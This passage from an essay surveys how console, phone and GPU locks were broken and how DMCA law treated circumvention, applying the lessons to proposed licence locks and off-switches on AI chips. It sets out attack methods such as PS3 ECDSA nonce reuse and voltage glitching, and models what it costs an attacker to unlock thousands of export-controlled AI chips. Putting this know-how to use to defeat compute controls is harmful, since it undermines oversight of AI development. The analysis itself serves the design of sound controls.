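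The misplaced secret was a decryption key in the hidden code. The code travelled unencrypted to the processor over a connection on the circuit board. Microsoft's developers thought this connection was too fast for anyone to listen in, according to a former employee whom Steil cites. Equipment that could do so cost more than 25,000 dollars. Andrew Huang did it as a graduate student at MIT and described his method in *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002). He soldered a small circuit board, of a type that cost 33 dollars, onto the connection and recorded the traffic with a programmable chip left over from his thesis work. He then tried each run of 16 bytes in the recording as the key until one worked. Every Xbox contained the same key, so he only had to do this once.

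The check on the boot loader used the wrong cipher. The hidden code decrypted the boot loader with RC4 and checked only the last four bytes. This would be a reasonable test with a cipher in which one wrong byte garbles everything after it, but RC4 decrypts each byte separately, so an attacker could rewrite the middle of the boot loader, leave the end alone and pass. Microsoft had accidentally left an older version of the hidden code in the flash memory, and that version used RC5, a cipher that does spread errors. Steil concluded that somebody had swapped the ciphers without understanding the difference. Huang, who found the old code first, had taken it for a clever decoy.

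Microsoft scrapped thousands of finished chips and added a hash based on the TEA algorithm, which was small enough to fit on the chip. Schneier's cryptography textbook warned against using TEA as a hash, because flipping two particular bits in a 32-bit number leaves the result unchanged. Steil's group read the warning and altered the boot loader in this way. They had extracted the new hidden code within two weeks of the revised consoles' release.

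One of the unchecked steps was the Xbox's response to a failed check. The hidden code was meant to switch itself off and run past the last address in memory, which makes an AMD processor stop with an error. Microsoft had planned to use AMD processors but changed to Intel, whose processors continue from address zero instead. A hacker known as visor put an instruction at address zero and made the check fail on purpose, and the Xbox ran his code.

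Other attacks started from genuine, signed games, many of which handled saved files carelessly. If a player's name in a saved game was too long, it overwrote part of the memory and the console ran code hidden in the file. Microsoft let every game run with full privileges, probably to gain a little speed, so this gave the attacker control of the whole machine. The attacker could then alter the Dashboard, the program that appears when there is no disc in the drive. The Dashboard checked every file it loaded except two fonts, so a prepared saved game on a USB stick could install Linux permanently without anyone opening the case.

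Microsoft repaired the Dashboard and blacklisted the old version. The hackers found the same fault in a second Microsoft program, which Microsoft also blacklisted. They then found it in an update program on the disc of every game that used Microsoft's online service. Microsoft had to leave that one alone because blacklisting it would have stopped those games from working. The AACS licensing body had the same trouble with films that people already owned.

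The rest of Steil's list is about management. Microsoft saved money on parts, showed the security code to too few people, and declined to scrap its chips a second time when more flaws appeared. It also ignored the Linux group, which had offered to keep the saved-game flaw quiet in return for a way to run Linux. The group had a working attack in January 2003 and published it in July. Steil was on the other side of the dispute from Microsoft, but anyone can check the technical errors he lists.

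In 2002, Huang advised trusting no connection inside the machine and having the first code to run check a public-key signature, so that reading the hidden code would no longer help anyone forge software. Sony used public-key signatures on the PlayStation 3 (PS3), but others still became able to sign software for it.

### The PlayStation 3 and the repeated number

Sony launched the PS3 in 2006 with an option to install Linux. A layer of software beneath Linux, called a hypervisor, blocked its access to parts of the machine. In 2009 Sony left the option out of a new, slimmer model. Early the next year George Hotz, already known for breaking the iPhone's restrictions, used an electrical disturbance in an older console's memory to get past the hypervisor. Sony responded with an update that removed Linux from the older consoles as well. Owners could refuse the update, but then they could no longer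 play online.

Within months somebody was selling a USB device that let owners run copied games. It worked because the PS3's hypervisor, unlike the one in Microsoft's Xbox 360, never checked whether a program was signed. Then, on 29 December 2010, the hacker group fail0verflow explained at a conference in Berlin how to calculate Sony's private signing keys. The slides, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan et al., 2010), include the mathematics.

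Sony signed programs with a method called ECDSA. Each signature consists of two numbers, R and S. To make one, the signer takes the program's hash, e, picks a random number, m, and computes R from m. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from R to m. The signer then uses the private key, k, to compute S. For two programs signed with the same m, R is also the same, and the two values of S are:

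S₁ = (e₁ + kR) / m

S₂ = (e₂ + kR) / m

An attacker knows everything here except k and m. Sony used the same m for every signature, so two signatures give two equations with two unknowns. Subtracting one equation from the other removes k and gives m = (e₁ − e₂) / (S₁ − S₂). Putting m back into the first equation gives k = (mS₁ − e₁) / R. If Sony had picked a new m each time, the two equations would have had three unknowns and the attacker could not have solved them.

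Suppose the private key is 6, the repeated number m is 4 and R is 3. A program with hash 10 gets S = (10 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 7, and one with hash 22 gets S = (22 + 3 × 6) / 4 = 10. The attacker finds m by calculating (10 − 22) / (7 − 10) = 4, then finds the private key by calculating (4 × 7 − 10) / 3 = 6. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a very large number, but the steps are the same.

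Anyone with the key can make signatures that a console cannot distinguish from Sony's. The group did not yet have every key. In the transcript *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010), one speaker admitted that they could not sign games and did not much care to. Four days later, Hotz published the PS3's root key, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). The group had also found a fault in one of the programs that start the console. They said this had broken the chain of trust for every PS3 already sold, because Sony could not update the component underneath.

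Sony's signing keys were never stored in the consoles. They leaked through the signatures on software that Sony itself had published.

### Whether hobbyists make the difference

In 2005 Steil had suggested that the Xbox was hacked before its rivals because Linux programmers, hobbyists and people who copied games all had to beat the same lock and used one another's results. Sony supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and the Linux programmers left it alone. At the 2010 talk Steil went further and said that if a company doesn't support Linux on its hardware, somebody will break the hardware to run it. He showed a list of devices and argued that hackers had broken nearly all of them to run their own software, with copied games as a side effect, though he added that "correlation is not causation".

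The table takes most of its times from that list. The last two rows rest on later reports.

| Console | Launch | Time to first break | Could owners run their own code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 2000 | Unknown | Yes, with Linux |
| GameCube | 2001 | 12 months | No |
| Xbox | 2001 | 4 months | No |
| Nintendo DS | 2004 | 6 months | No |
| PlayStation Portable | 2004 | 2 months | No |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | 12 months | Not at launch |
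| Wii | 2006 | 1 month | No |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | 4 years | Yes, until Sony removed Linux |
| PlayStation 4 | 2013 | About 2 years | No |
| Xbox One | 2013 | About 12 years | Only from 2016 |

Steil's list gives the time it took to hack six other consoles. Three were hacked within four months and all within a year, while the PS3 lasted four years. Yet the PS3 was not especially well protected, given the mistake with the random number. One of the speakers, marcan, wrote in a comment on Slashdot (2010) that ten months earlier there had been "basically no knowledge of the PS3". Simple flaws probably survived because few skilled people were looking for them, as Steil's explanation predicts.

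But the comparison rests on one console. The PlayStation 2 should be the other test, but Steil's list has only a question mark for when hackers broke it. "First break" also means different things in different rows. The list gives the Wii one month, while the speakers said pirates had chips for its disc drive from the start and hackers first ran their own code on it about a year after launch. Steil proposed counting the PS3's time to first break from when Sony closed it to Linux, which gives 12 months, similar to the Xbox 360. He seems to count from the launch of the slim model, though owners of older PS3s could still run Linux for several months after that.

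Letting owners run Linux did not deter everyone from attacking the PS3, and it gave attackers a place to start. Some owners had used Linux to get around Sony's limits on 3D graphics, and Hotz launched his attack from it. The people who argue that Linux support deterred attacks wanted consoles to run Linux, so they are not neutral, though they are good witnesses to their own motives.

In March 2016 Microsoft announced that anyone would be able to use an ordinary Xbox One to develop software (SiliconANGLE, 2016). Owners can switch between this Developer Mode and the normal one, but they can't play games they have bought while in Developer Mode, according to C# Corner's *Developer Mode Activation In Xbox Console*. At first their programs could use 448 megabytes of the console's 8 gigabytes of memory, and Microsoft planned to raise this to 1 gigabyte, according to MCV's *Early preview build of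 Dev Mode out now*. Developer Mode let hobbyists run emulators for old games without breaking the console's security, and it didn't help pirates.

Developer Mode is close to what Steil had asked for, and nobody publicly broke the Xbox One for ten years after the mode was announced. But the console had already lasted more than two years by then, so Developer Mode can't explain the whole period. Commenters on Hacker News suggested another reason, that most of its games also came out on the PC, where they were easier to copy.

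Microsoft had also corrected the design. In his talk on the console's security, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, Tony Chen (2019) said that Microsoft and AMD had built a custom chip and assumed that an attacker could tamper with anything read from the flash memory, the hard drive or even the main memory. By contrast, in 2001 Microsoft had trusted a connection because it was fast. Chen claimed that the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4 were the first consoles to go almost six years without hackers enabling piracy or cheating. The claim was weaker for the PlayStation 4, because fail0verflow had shown Linux running on one at a conference in December 2015.

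In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen finally broke the original Xbox One's security. According to his summary, *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), he attacked the first code the chip runs because that code can't change. Microsoft signed every later layer separately and kept changing the keys, so breaking one version gave no access to the next. Gaasedelen disturbed the processor's power supply twice during start-up, first making it skip the step that protects its memory and then making it jump to his own code.

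Each disturbance works about one time in a hundred, so both work in the same attempt about one time in 10,000, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. At one attempt a second, success would take nearly three hours on average, but finding the right timing took millions of attempts. Microsoft can't repair the flaw because it is in the silicon. However, TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* (2026) calls the attack impractical for widespread use and says it is limited to the original model. Microsoft had already added protection against such disturbances to a later model, the Xbox One X, according to slides by Weston (2018), *Hardening With Hardware*.

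### Jailbreaking the iPhone

Jailbreaking an iPhone means using a flaw to get past Apple's rule that the phone runs only software Apple has approved. When the iPhone went on sale in 2007, outside programmers had no way to put their own apps on it. According to the 2010 slides by bushing and colleagues, hackers broke its protections in 11 days, to run their own programs and to use the phone with other mobile networks. Hackers broke the iPad's protections in one day in 2010. For a while, owners could jailbreak some models by visiting a web page.

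Jailbreaking has since become rare. Apple designs its own processors and has added hardware to them that prevents changes to the kernel after the phone starts and makes it harder to misuse a program's memory. A jailbreak that once needed one or two flaws now needs a series of them. Since 2009, Apple's servers have also had to approve each installation of the operating system, so once Apple stops approving an old version, an owner can't go back to it to use a known flaw. More than a year after iOS 17 came out in September 2023, there was still no public jailbreak for it on phones with Apple's newer processors.

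These defences did not stop checkm8, an attack a researcher published in 2019 on the first code that runs on the chip of every model from the iPhone 4S to the iPhone X. Apple could not fix the flaw in those phones. But the attacker needs to connect the phone to a computer, the effect disappears when the phone restarts, and newer models don't have the flaw.

Money also changed what people did with flaws, because someone who gave a jailbreak away showed Apple what to fix and lost the chance to sell it. In 2015 Zerodium, a company that buys flaws and sells them to governments, offered a million dollars for a way to jailbreak an iPhone remotely, and later announced that a team had earned the reward. Apple began paying researchers in 2016, at first up to 200,000 dollars, and raised its top reward to a million in 2019 and two million in 2025.

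The lack of public jailbreaks therefore doesn't show that nobody can break into an iPhone. Companies such as NSO Group, an Israeli spyware firm, have kept finding ways in for their government customers. The times in the console table have the same defect, since they cover only announced breaks.

Owners also had less reason to jailbreak. Apple opened its App Store in 2008 and gradually copied features that people had jailbroken their phones to get. Since 2015, anyone with a Mac and a free Apple account has been able to install their own programs on their phone, although the programs stop working after a week. Like Microsoft's Developer Mode, this satisfies some hobbyists without helping pirates. Its effect is as hard to isolate as Developer Mode's, because the phone's defences were improving at the same time.

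The pressure to open the iPhone now comes mostly from competitors and governments. Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite*, sued Apple in 2020 over its control of apps and payments. American copyright officials have exempted phone jailbreaking from the ban on breaking digital locks. European law has required Apple to allow other companies' app stores on iPhones in the EU since March 2024, and a similar law took effect in Japan in December 2025. But even in Europe, Apple still checks and signs each app from another store before an iPhone will install it.

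### Why some of these locks lasted

The Xbox One and recent iPhones suggest that a signature check can keep millions of owners from running unapproved software for years when the maker controls the design, the updates and the online services. Microsoft and Apple could put the first code the device runs, along with its keys, inside a processor designed for the purpose. They could fix flaws in all the software that runs after that code, and most owners accepted the updates because they wanted to keep playing online or installing apps.

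Updates alone could not keep a console restricted to signed software. Microsoft could update the first Xbox online, but it could not repair the cheap standard parts it had built the console from. Sony could update the PS3, but not the parts that start it.

A company that makes DNA synthesisers could copy the good designs, but a machine kept offline would have only the protection it had when it left the factory.

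## What breaking one device gains an attacker

In 2002 four Microsoft engineers argued in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* that no copy protection could stop popular films, songs and programs from spreading for free. Two of them, Peter Biddle and Paul England, had worked on Palladium from its beginnings, though the four wrote that the opinions were their own and not necessarily Microsoft's. They used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, including home-burned discs and file-sharing programs, and not for hidden websites, its usual meaning now.

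"The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution" assumes that some buyers of any mass-market product will get a version they can copy, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link those people. On these assumptions, a protection system has to stop every buyer. If it stops all but one in a million, that one person can share the film, and everyone else can download an unprotected copy.

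The seller then has to compete with the free copy. A song with DRM costs money, and the buyer can do less with it than with the same song from a file-sharing network, so stronger protection can drive customers away. Biddle and colleagues thought a company would probably earn more by selling unprotected songs, and had to compete on "convenience and low cost rather than additional security". Films were safer in 2002 because they took so long to download that most people would rather pay a few dollars to rent one.

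The argument depends heavily on how easily copies spread, as the engineers acknowledged. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if any copy could reach everyone instantly, but weak DRM would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because somebody in each group would have to break it. Until the mid-1990s, friends swapped cassettes and floppy disks by hand. Websites full of music files followed, but copyright owners could get them closed by writing to the university or company that hosted them. Napster, which started in 1999, left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index, and a court ordered it to police that index. Gnutella had no central point to attack, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and lawyers could identify them.

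Biddle and colleagues expected the law to keep hurting the large public networks. They thought students and families would then share files privately over the internet, and people who belonged to several groups would carry popular files between them. They had not measured how fast this would happen and said such studies would be useful.

Even perfect copy protection would leave what engineers call the analog hole. To be watched, a film has to leave the protected system as light and sound, and anyone can record those with a camera and a microphone. The recording loses some quality, but digital copies of it lose no more. Encrypting the cable, as HDCP does, protects the film only as far as the screen. According to Biddle and colleagues, cable and satellite subscribers in 2002 could record television programmes and films on a PC without a camera, using a video-capture card costing about 100 dollars,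 and then share them.

### Breaking a machine instead of copying a film

Breaking a device that controls actions gains an attacker less than breaking a DVD player, because a film can be copied and shared online but a chip cannot. Someone who breaks the lock on one AI chip gets the use of that chip only. The first assumption of the darknet argument probably still holds, since somebody will manage to break a device, but the break doesn't directly help the owners of other devices.

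Other attackers may gain indirectly when one device is broken, because the method of attack is information and can spread like a film. The DeCSS program that decrypted DVDs ended up on websites, in newsgroups and on T-shirts. Biddle and three colleagues assumed that attackers would always manage to break individual devices. They called a design strong if what an attacker learned from one device didn't help with the next, and weak against "break once, break everywhere" attacks if it did. Security engineers also call this kind of attack a class break. Once somebody has found it, it works on every device of the same design with almost no extra effort.

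What a broken device produces can also spread. A laboratory that unlocks one DNA synthesiser may need only that one, because a virus makes its own copies. An AI model is a file, so a developer who trains one on unlocked chips can give it to anybody. But training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and an attacker would have to unlock thousands of them first. Running a finished model takes far fewer. Device locks therefore seem better suited to preventing the training of large models than to preventing the use of stolen ones or the making of a virus.

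Biddle and colleagues also considered devices that refuse to do something, which are closer to the current proposals than DVDs are. The film and music industries wanted to hide a watermark in each work so that players could detect it and demand a licence. Biddle's group thought this would fail because all the detectors would typically share one secret key. Once somebody extracted and published the key, the hardware would be ineffective, perhaps within days of going on sale, though customers expected to keep it for years. A player with a detector would also be less useful than one without, so few people would buy it unless the law required detectors.

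Later designs can avoid the shared secret by checking signatures, as games consoles do, so opening one chip would reveal nothing that unlocks the others. Biddle and colleagues similarly thought that programs tied to one computer were easier to protect than films, because the designer only has to prevent tampering, not hide a secret. But they added that attackers had so far broken every such system.

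### The cost of unlocking many devices

A simple formula separates these cases:

total cost = F + n × u

F is the one-time cost of finding an attack, n is the number of devices the attacker has to break, and u is the cost of applying the attack to each device.

An attacker has to break only one device to leak a film. With a capture card, developing the attack costs almost nothing and carrying it out on one device costs about 100 dollars, so the total is about 100 dollars however many people watch the copy.

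For a class break in software, the cost per device, u, is close to zero. The total is therefore about F, the fixed cost of developing the attack, whether the attacker has ten devices or ten million. If whoever finds the attack gives it away, nobody else has to pay F. The saved-game attacks on the first Xbox worked like this.

When an attack requires physical work on each device, the effort per device is large, and the total across many devices can be much larger than the effort of developing the attack. For example, an attacker has to repeat Markus Gaasedelen's power-supply attack on every Xbox One they want to break.

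The difference matters for plans to make AI chips stop working without an up-to-date licence. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) prioritises stopping attacks that cost little and work on thousands of chips. Delicate changes to each chip's hardware would be much harder for many attackers. A later proposal, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025), assumes that the main opponent is a secret project with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock 10,000 chips or more.

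Suppose the project needs exactly 10,000 chips at 30,000 dollars each, or 300 million dollars in all. The table shows three possible attacks. All its figures, like the chip price, are unmeasured assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

| Attack | F | u | n × u | Total | Share of the chips' price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw shared by every chip | $5 million | $10 | $0.1 million | $5.1 million | 1.7% |
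| Changing a part on each circuit board | $5 million | $2,000 | $20 million | $25 million | 8.3% |
| Altering the circuits inside each chip | $20 million | $50,000 | $500 million | $520 million | 173% |

Breaking the lock through a software flaw adds less than 2 percent to the cost of the chips, which would hardly deter anyone who could afford them. Altering the circuits costs 520 million dollars, more than the chips themselves. An attacker who could buy unlocked chips on the black market at twice the normal price would do that instead, since it would add only 300 million dollars. An attacker with no other source might still alter the circuits, because the chips and the attack together cost 820 million dollars, which is within the project's budget. The total would exceed the budget only if u rose above 68,000 dollars.

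The cost per chip should also include failures. If the attack ruined half of the chips, the attacker would have to buy 20,000 to end up with 10,000, which would add 300 million dollars, not counting any extra work. Time also limits the attack. At one day per chip, a single machine would need more than 27 years to alter 10,000 chips, and a hundred machines would need a hundred days. Buying a hundred machines might attract attention.

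Petrie's 2025 design is meant to raise u by putting thousands of separate checks in each chip, so that an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the surrounding circuits. This would do little against a software flaw that bypassed all the checks at once, so the estimate of u depends mostly on whether such a flaw exists.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, tried something like this on its graphics cards in 2021. People "mined" the cryptocurrency Ethereum, earning coins by having computers repeat a calculation over and over. Graphics cards did this well, and when the price of Ethereum rose sharply, miners bought so many that gamers had trouble finding any.

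In February 2021 Nvidia's *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* announced that the driver for a new card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about 50 percent. (A driver is the program a computer uses to control a piece of hardware.) The company would sell miners a separate line of cards that couldn't be connected to a screen. Nvidia said it wanted gamers to get the gaming cards, but it also had commercial reasons. In *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, on the hardware site AnandTech, Ryan Smith (2021) pointed out that the mining cards sold for higher prices. Miners would also have fewer used gaming cards to sell when the boom ended, and a glut of those had hurt the market in 2018.

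Ethereum mining was easy to recognise because it consists almost entirely of reading from random places in a card's memory, so the memory's speed determines how fast the card can mine. Games and most other programs behave differently, and Smith had not seen the limit slow anything else on the RTX 3060. But the limit covered little besides Ethereum. A day after the announcement, Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* reported a test in which the card mined other coins at full speed.

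Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining* reports that Nvidia told reporters the card's limit on Ethereum mining was "not just a driver thing". The driver, the chip and the card's built-in firmware had to complete a secure exchange. The card also accepted only drivers and firmware that Nvidia had signed, so miners couldn't simply install an altered driver.

Nvidia then released a signed driver without the full mining limit. Version 470.05 went to developers and people testing early versions of Windows in March 2021. Nvidia said it had included code meant for internal development by accident, and withdrew the driver. Smith (2021) explained in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* that the withdrawal made little difference, because people had already copied the driver, its signature was genuine, and it had no expiry date, so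 the cards would still accept it. But some other checks still worked, including one on the width of the connection between the card and the computer. The driver also ran only on Windows, while large mining companies preferred Linux.

In May Nvidia started selling revised cards whose firmware rejected drivers older than a set version. It extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling's announcement for Nvidia, refers only to newly manufactured cards, so the cards people already owned kept their full speed.

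Miners got around the new limit in stages, as the table shows.

| Date | What happened | Ethereum mining speed, as a share of the card's full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February 2021 | The RTX 3060 goes on sale | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia releases the wrong driver | Up to 100% on some Windows PCs |
| May 2021 | Nvidia sells revised cards | About 50% |
| 15 August 2021 | A new version of NBMiner, a mining program | 68–70% |
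| 7 May 2022 | A new version of QuickMiner, another mining program | 100% on most cards |
| 19 May 2022 | QuickMiner adds the two cards with the newest limit | 90% on those cards |

The August figure comes from TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021). Another program used the remaining 30 percent of the card to mine a second coin at the same time. NiceHash, the company behind QuickMiner, announced the full unlock in a post quoted by The Cryptonomist. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* confirmed the claim by testing an RTX 3080 Ti, whose speed rose from 77 million hashes a second to between 108 and 110 million. Nvidia's third version of the limit lasted only twelve days longer, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

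Customers disagreed about the limit from the start. The security company Sophos found that some gamers were pleased, while others complained that they used the same card for games and mining. One asked why the limit didn't break competition law. NiceHash told reporters that the limit "did not discourage miners at all", a remark repeated in PC Gamer's *Miners say Nvidia's cryptocurrency limiter hasn't deterred them from buying GPUs*. NiceHash made its money from miners, so it had reason to exaggerate, but some of the cards were selling on eBay for twice their list price early in 2022. Prices fell sharply that spring, but mining had also become much less profitable by then, so the fall is weak evidence of the limit's effect.

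This was a class break in software. In the formula, u was close to zero because a miner only had to download and run a program, without opening the card. The same program worked on nearly every model. The driver that Nvidia released by mistake took miners even less effort, because Nvidia had already written it.

Nobody has published what F was, but Lapsus$, a hacking group that had broken into Nvidia's computers, offered to sell a full bypass for a million dollars, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Hacker Seeks $1 Million for LHR Ethereum Bypass* (2022). The article called it doubtful that even a large mining company would pay, since free programs already recovered part of the speed and Ethereum's developers were planning to end mining. Mining earnings at the time mostly support that doubt. A fast card earned about 3.50 dollars a day that May, so the 30 percent of speed that free programs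 had not recovered was worth about a dollar a day. A miner with 1,000 cards would have needed more than two and a half years to earn back the million, and one with 10,000 cards about three months. NiceHash released its own full bypass within a few months.

Nvidia's mining limit is an imperfect comparison for AI chips. Nvidia earned money from every card a miner bought, so it had less reason to keep improving the limit than a government would have to keep a weapons programme from using its chips. The limit also had to distinguish one kind of calculation from another, so miners could look for ways to disguise their work. Petrie thinks a licence would be simpler to build because the chip would only have to count its running time, whatever the work.

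A licence would not prevent the mistake with the driver. If a chip maker signs and releases one faulty version of its firmware, owners can go on using it for as long as their chips accept it. Petrie proposes a counter in the chip that can only go up and sets the oldest version the chip will run. But somebody has to raise the counter on every chip already sold, and an owner who wants to escape the licence has no reason to do it, so Petrie suggests that chips prove to the regulator that their owners have raised it.

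## Laws that protect locks and laws that require them

Film studios and record companies expected people to break some of their locks, so they asked governments to make breaking them illegal. In the United States, Congress did so in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). *The Anti-Circumvention Rules of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act*, a guide by the law firm Stoel Rives, attributes the law mainly to the spread of personal computers and the internet, which let people make and distribute exact copies of music and films.

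### What Section 1201 forbids

Section 1201 of the DMCA bans both getting past a lock and supplying the means to do it. The text, as reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids anyone to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Decrypting a DVD without permission is an example. Congress delayed the ban on circumvention for two years, until October 2000.

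The ban on tools took effect at once. Nobody may make, import, sell or give away a device, program or service that is mainly for circumvention, that has little other commercial use, or that the seller markets for circumvention. The ban also covers tools for defeating copy controls, which stop people from copying a work they can already open. Getting past a copy control doesn't itself violate Section 1201, though the copying may infringe copyright.

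A copyright owner can sue for actual losses, or for $200 to $2,500 for each act or tool. Someone who breaks the rules deliberately and for profit commits a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence.

The Act has permanent exceptions for encryption research, security testing and making programs work together, but they are narrow. An encryption researcher, for example, has to ask the copyright owner for permission first. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, also exempts people when the ban would hinder their lawful use of a type of work. There were only two exemptions in 2000, one for people who wanted to see which websites a filtering program blocked. Later ones have covered phone jailbreaking and, since 2016, much security research. In 2015 the Librarian let owners of 3D printers bypass chips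 that rejected other companies' plastic.

These exemptions expire after three years unless the Librarian renews them. They also cover only the act of bypassing a lock, so someone may be allowed to bypass one but have no lawful way to get a tool for doing so.

The European Union followed in 2001 with a directive that requires member states to ban circumvention and the trade in circumvention tools. It has no three-yearly review. If copyright owners don't voluntarily allow certain lawful uses of locked works, such as some copying by libraries, governments must make sure those uses are possible.

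Rights holders defend the breadth of the American rule. The Copyright Alliance's *Anti-Circumvention of Technological Protection Measures* argues that the law must protect access controls "even in the absence of any nexus to infringing conduct" because that protection encourages companies to put their works online. American courts disagree about whether a copyright owner must show a link to infringement.

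### The effect on copying

In January 2000 eight film studios sued people who had posted DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, under the ban on circumvention tools. The other defendants in *Universal City Studios v. Reimerdes* settled, leaving Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*. Nobody accused Corley of copying films, and he hadn't written the program. His magazine had put DeCSS on its website and, after the judge ordered it to stop, had linked to other sites that offered it. In August 2000 the judge prohibited the links as well.

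Corley's lawyers argued that Linux users needed DeCSS to play their discs, that buyers needed it to make fair use of films, and that the constitution protects computer code as speech. The appeals court agreed in 2001 that code is speech, but ruled that the government could still restrict its function of decrypting films. Norway had no such law, so prosecutors there charged Jon Johansen, who had written DeCSS, with breaking into data he had no right to see. Norwegian courts acquitted him twice in 2003.

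Section 1201 kept DVD-copying programs out of the shops. In 2004 American courts ordered 321 Studios to stop selling its popular copying program, and the company closed that summer. In 2009 a judge blocked RealNetworks' RealDVD, which added its own encryption to each copy to prevent sharing. But DeCSS and its successors remained free to download, and SlySoft went on selling its Blu-ray copying software from Antigua until 2016.

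Sony had a similar experience with the PlayStation 3. It sued George Hotz in January 2011, days after he published the console's root key. Hotz settled three months later and promised not to do it again, but the key stayed online. The law may have reduced casual copying by people who would have bought a program for it in a shop but would not have looked for one online, though it is hard to say by how much.

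### The effect on researchers and competitors

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and technology companies, challenged the public to remove four watermarks it was considering for music. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, led a team that said it had defeated all four. The team gave up the prize money, which would have required keeping the method secret, and prepared a paper for a conference in April 2001. The Recording Industry Association of America then wrote to Felten that publication could expose the team to a lawsuit under the DMCA, and the team withdrew the paper.

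Felten and his colleagues sued in June for a ruling that they could publish. The association replied that it had never meant to sue them, and they presented the paper in August. A judge dismissed their case because the threat was gone. The threat delayed the paper by less than four months, but the researchers needed lawyers to publish it and got no ruling that would protect later researchers.

In July 2001, FBI agents arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, after he gave a talk on e-book security at a hackers' conference in Las Vegas. He had worked on a program, sold by his Moscow employer ElcomSoft, that removed the restrictions from Adobe's e-books. After protests, Adobe withdrew its support for the prosecution within a week, but Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail. Prosecutors later agreed to drop the charges against him if he testified in the case against ElcomSoft.

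A jury acquitted ElcomSoft in December 2002. The foreman said jurors had found the law confusing. They thought the program was illegal but didn't believe the company had meant to break the law, which prosecutors had to prove.

In August 2001 Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, announced that he had broken HDCP, the encryption on video cables. He wouldn't publish the details because he often travelled to the United States and feared liability under the DMCA. Crosby and his co-authors published their own attack on HDCP within months. In 2003 a publisher dropped Andrew Huang's book about the Xbox for fear of the DMCA, and he sold it himself. Huang and Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, later challenged Section 1201 as a restriction on free speech. An appeals court rejected their challenge to the section as a whole in 2024.

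Companies also tried to use Section 1201 against competitors whose products were unrelated to film piracy. Lexmark put chips in its toner cartridges that exchanged codes with the printer, and the printer worked only if the codes matched. Static Control sold a chip that gave the right codes, so other companies could refill the cartridges. Lexmark argued that this chip circumvented a lock on the copyrighted program that ran the printer, and won an injunction in 2003.

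The appeals court overturned the injunction in October 2004. Anyone who bought the printer could read the program straight from its memory, so the codes didn't control access to it. The court compared them to a lock on the back door of a house whose front door had none. Lexmark would have had a stronger case if it had encrypted the program.

A year later another appeals court ruled against volunteers who had written BnetD, a free server for playing Blizzard's games online without Blizzard's own service. Blizzard's server checked that each player had a genuine copy, and BnetD didn't, so it also worked with pirated ones. The volunteers had studied how Blizzard's server communicated, much as Samba's developers had studied Microsoft's, but the exception for making programs work together didn't protect them.

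### Laws that would have required locks

Section 1201 protects locks but mostly doesn't require anyone to install them. Electronics makers don't have to design their products to respond to any particular protection measure, except that analog video recorders must obey an anti-copying signal that was already common on commercial tapes. The studios wanted more, because a computer that ignores a restriction is as useful to someone making copies as one that breaks it.

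In March 2002 Senator Ernest "Fritz" Hollings, who chaired the Senate's commerce committee, introduced a bill to require approved copy protection in almost any device or program that could handle copyrighted works in digital form. Electronics companies, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on a standard. If they failed, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have written one. Anderson nicknamed the trusted computing chip the "Fritz chip" after Hollings.

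Disney and News Corporation supported the bill. Intel's Leslie Vadasz told Hollings's committee that a mandate would hold back innovation, and other computer companies and consumer groups also objected. Intel, IBM and Microsoft were already designing trusted computing hardware, so they accepted building protection into PCs but didn't want Congress or the film studios to decide how it worked. Senator Patrick Leahy, who chaired the judiciary committee, opposed the bill, and it never reached a vote.

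In November 2003 the FCC tried a narrower rule, ordering makers of digital television receivers to obey a "broadcast flag", a few bits in the signal that marked a programme as protected. From July 2005, new receivers would have had to limit recordings and outputs of flagged programmes to technologies the FCC had approved. The broadcasts stayed unencrypted, so anyone with an older or home-made receiver could have ignored the flag.

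The American Library Association, other library groups, EFF and consumer organisations sued the FCC. In May 2005 the court struck down the broadcast flag rule in *American Library Association v. FCC*, because Congress had given the agency power over devices only while they were receiving a broadcast, and the flag controlled what they did afterwards. The court didn't decide whether the flag was a good idea. Congress could have authorised it, and the studios asked for a new law, but Congress never passed one.

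### Printers that refuse to make gun parts

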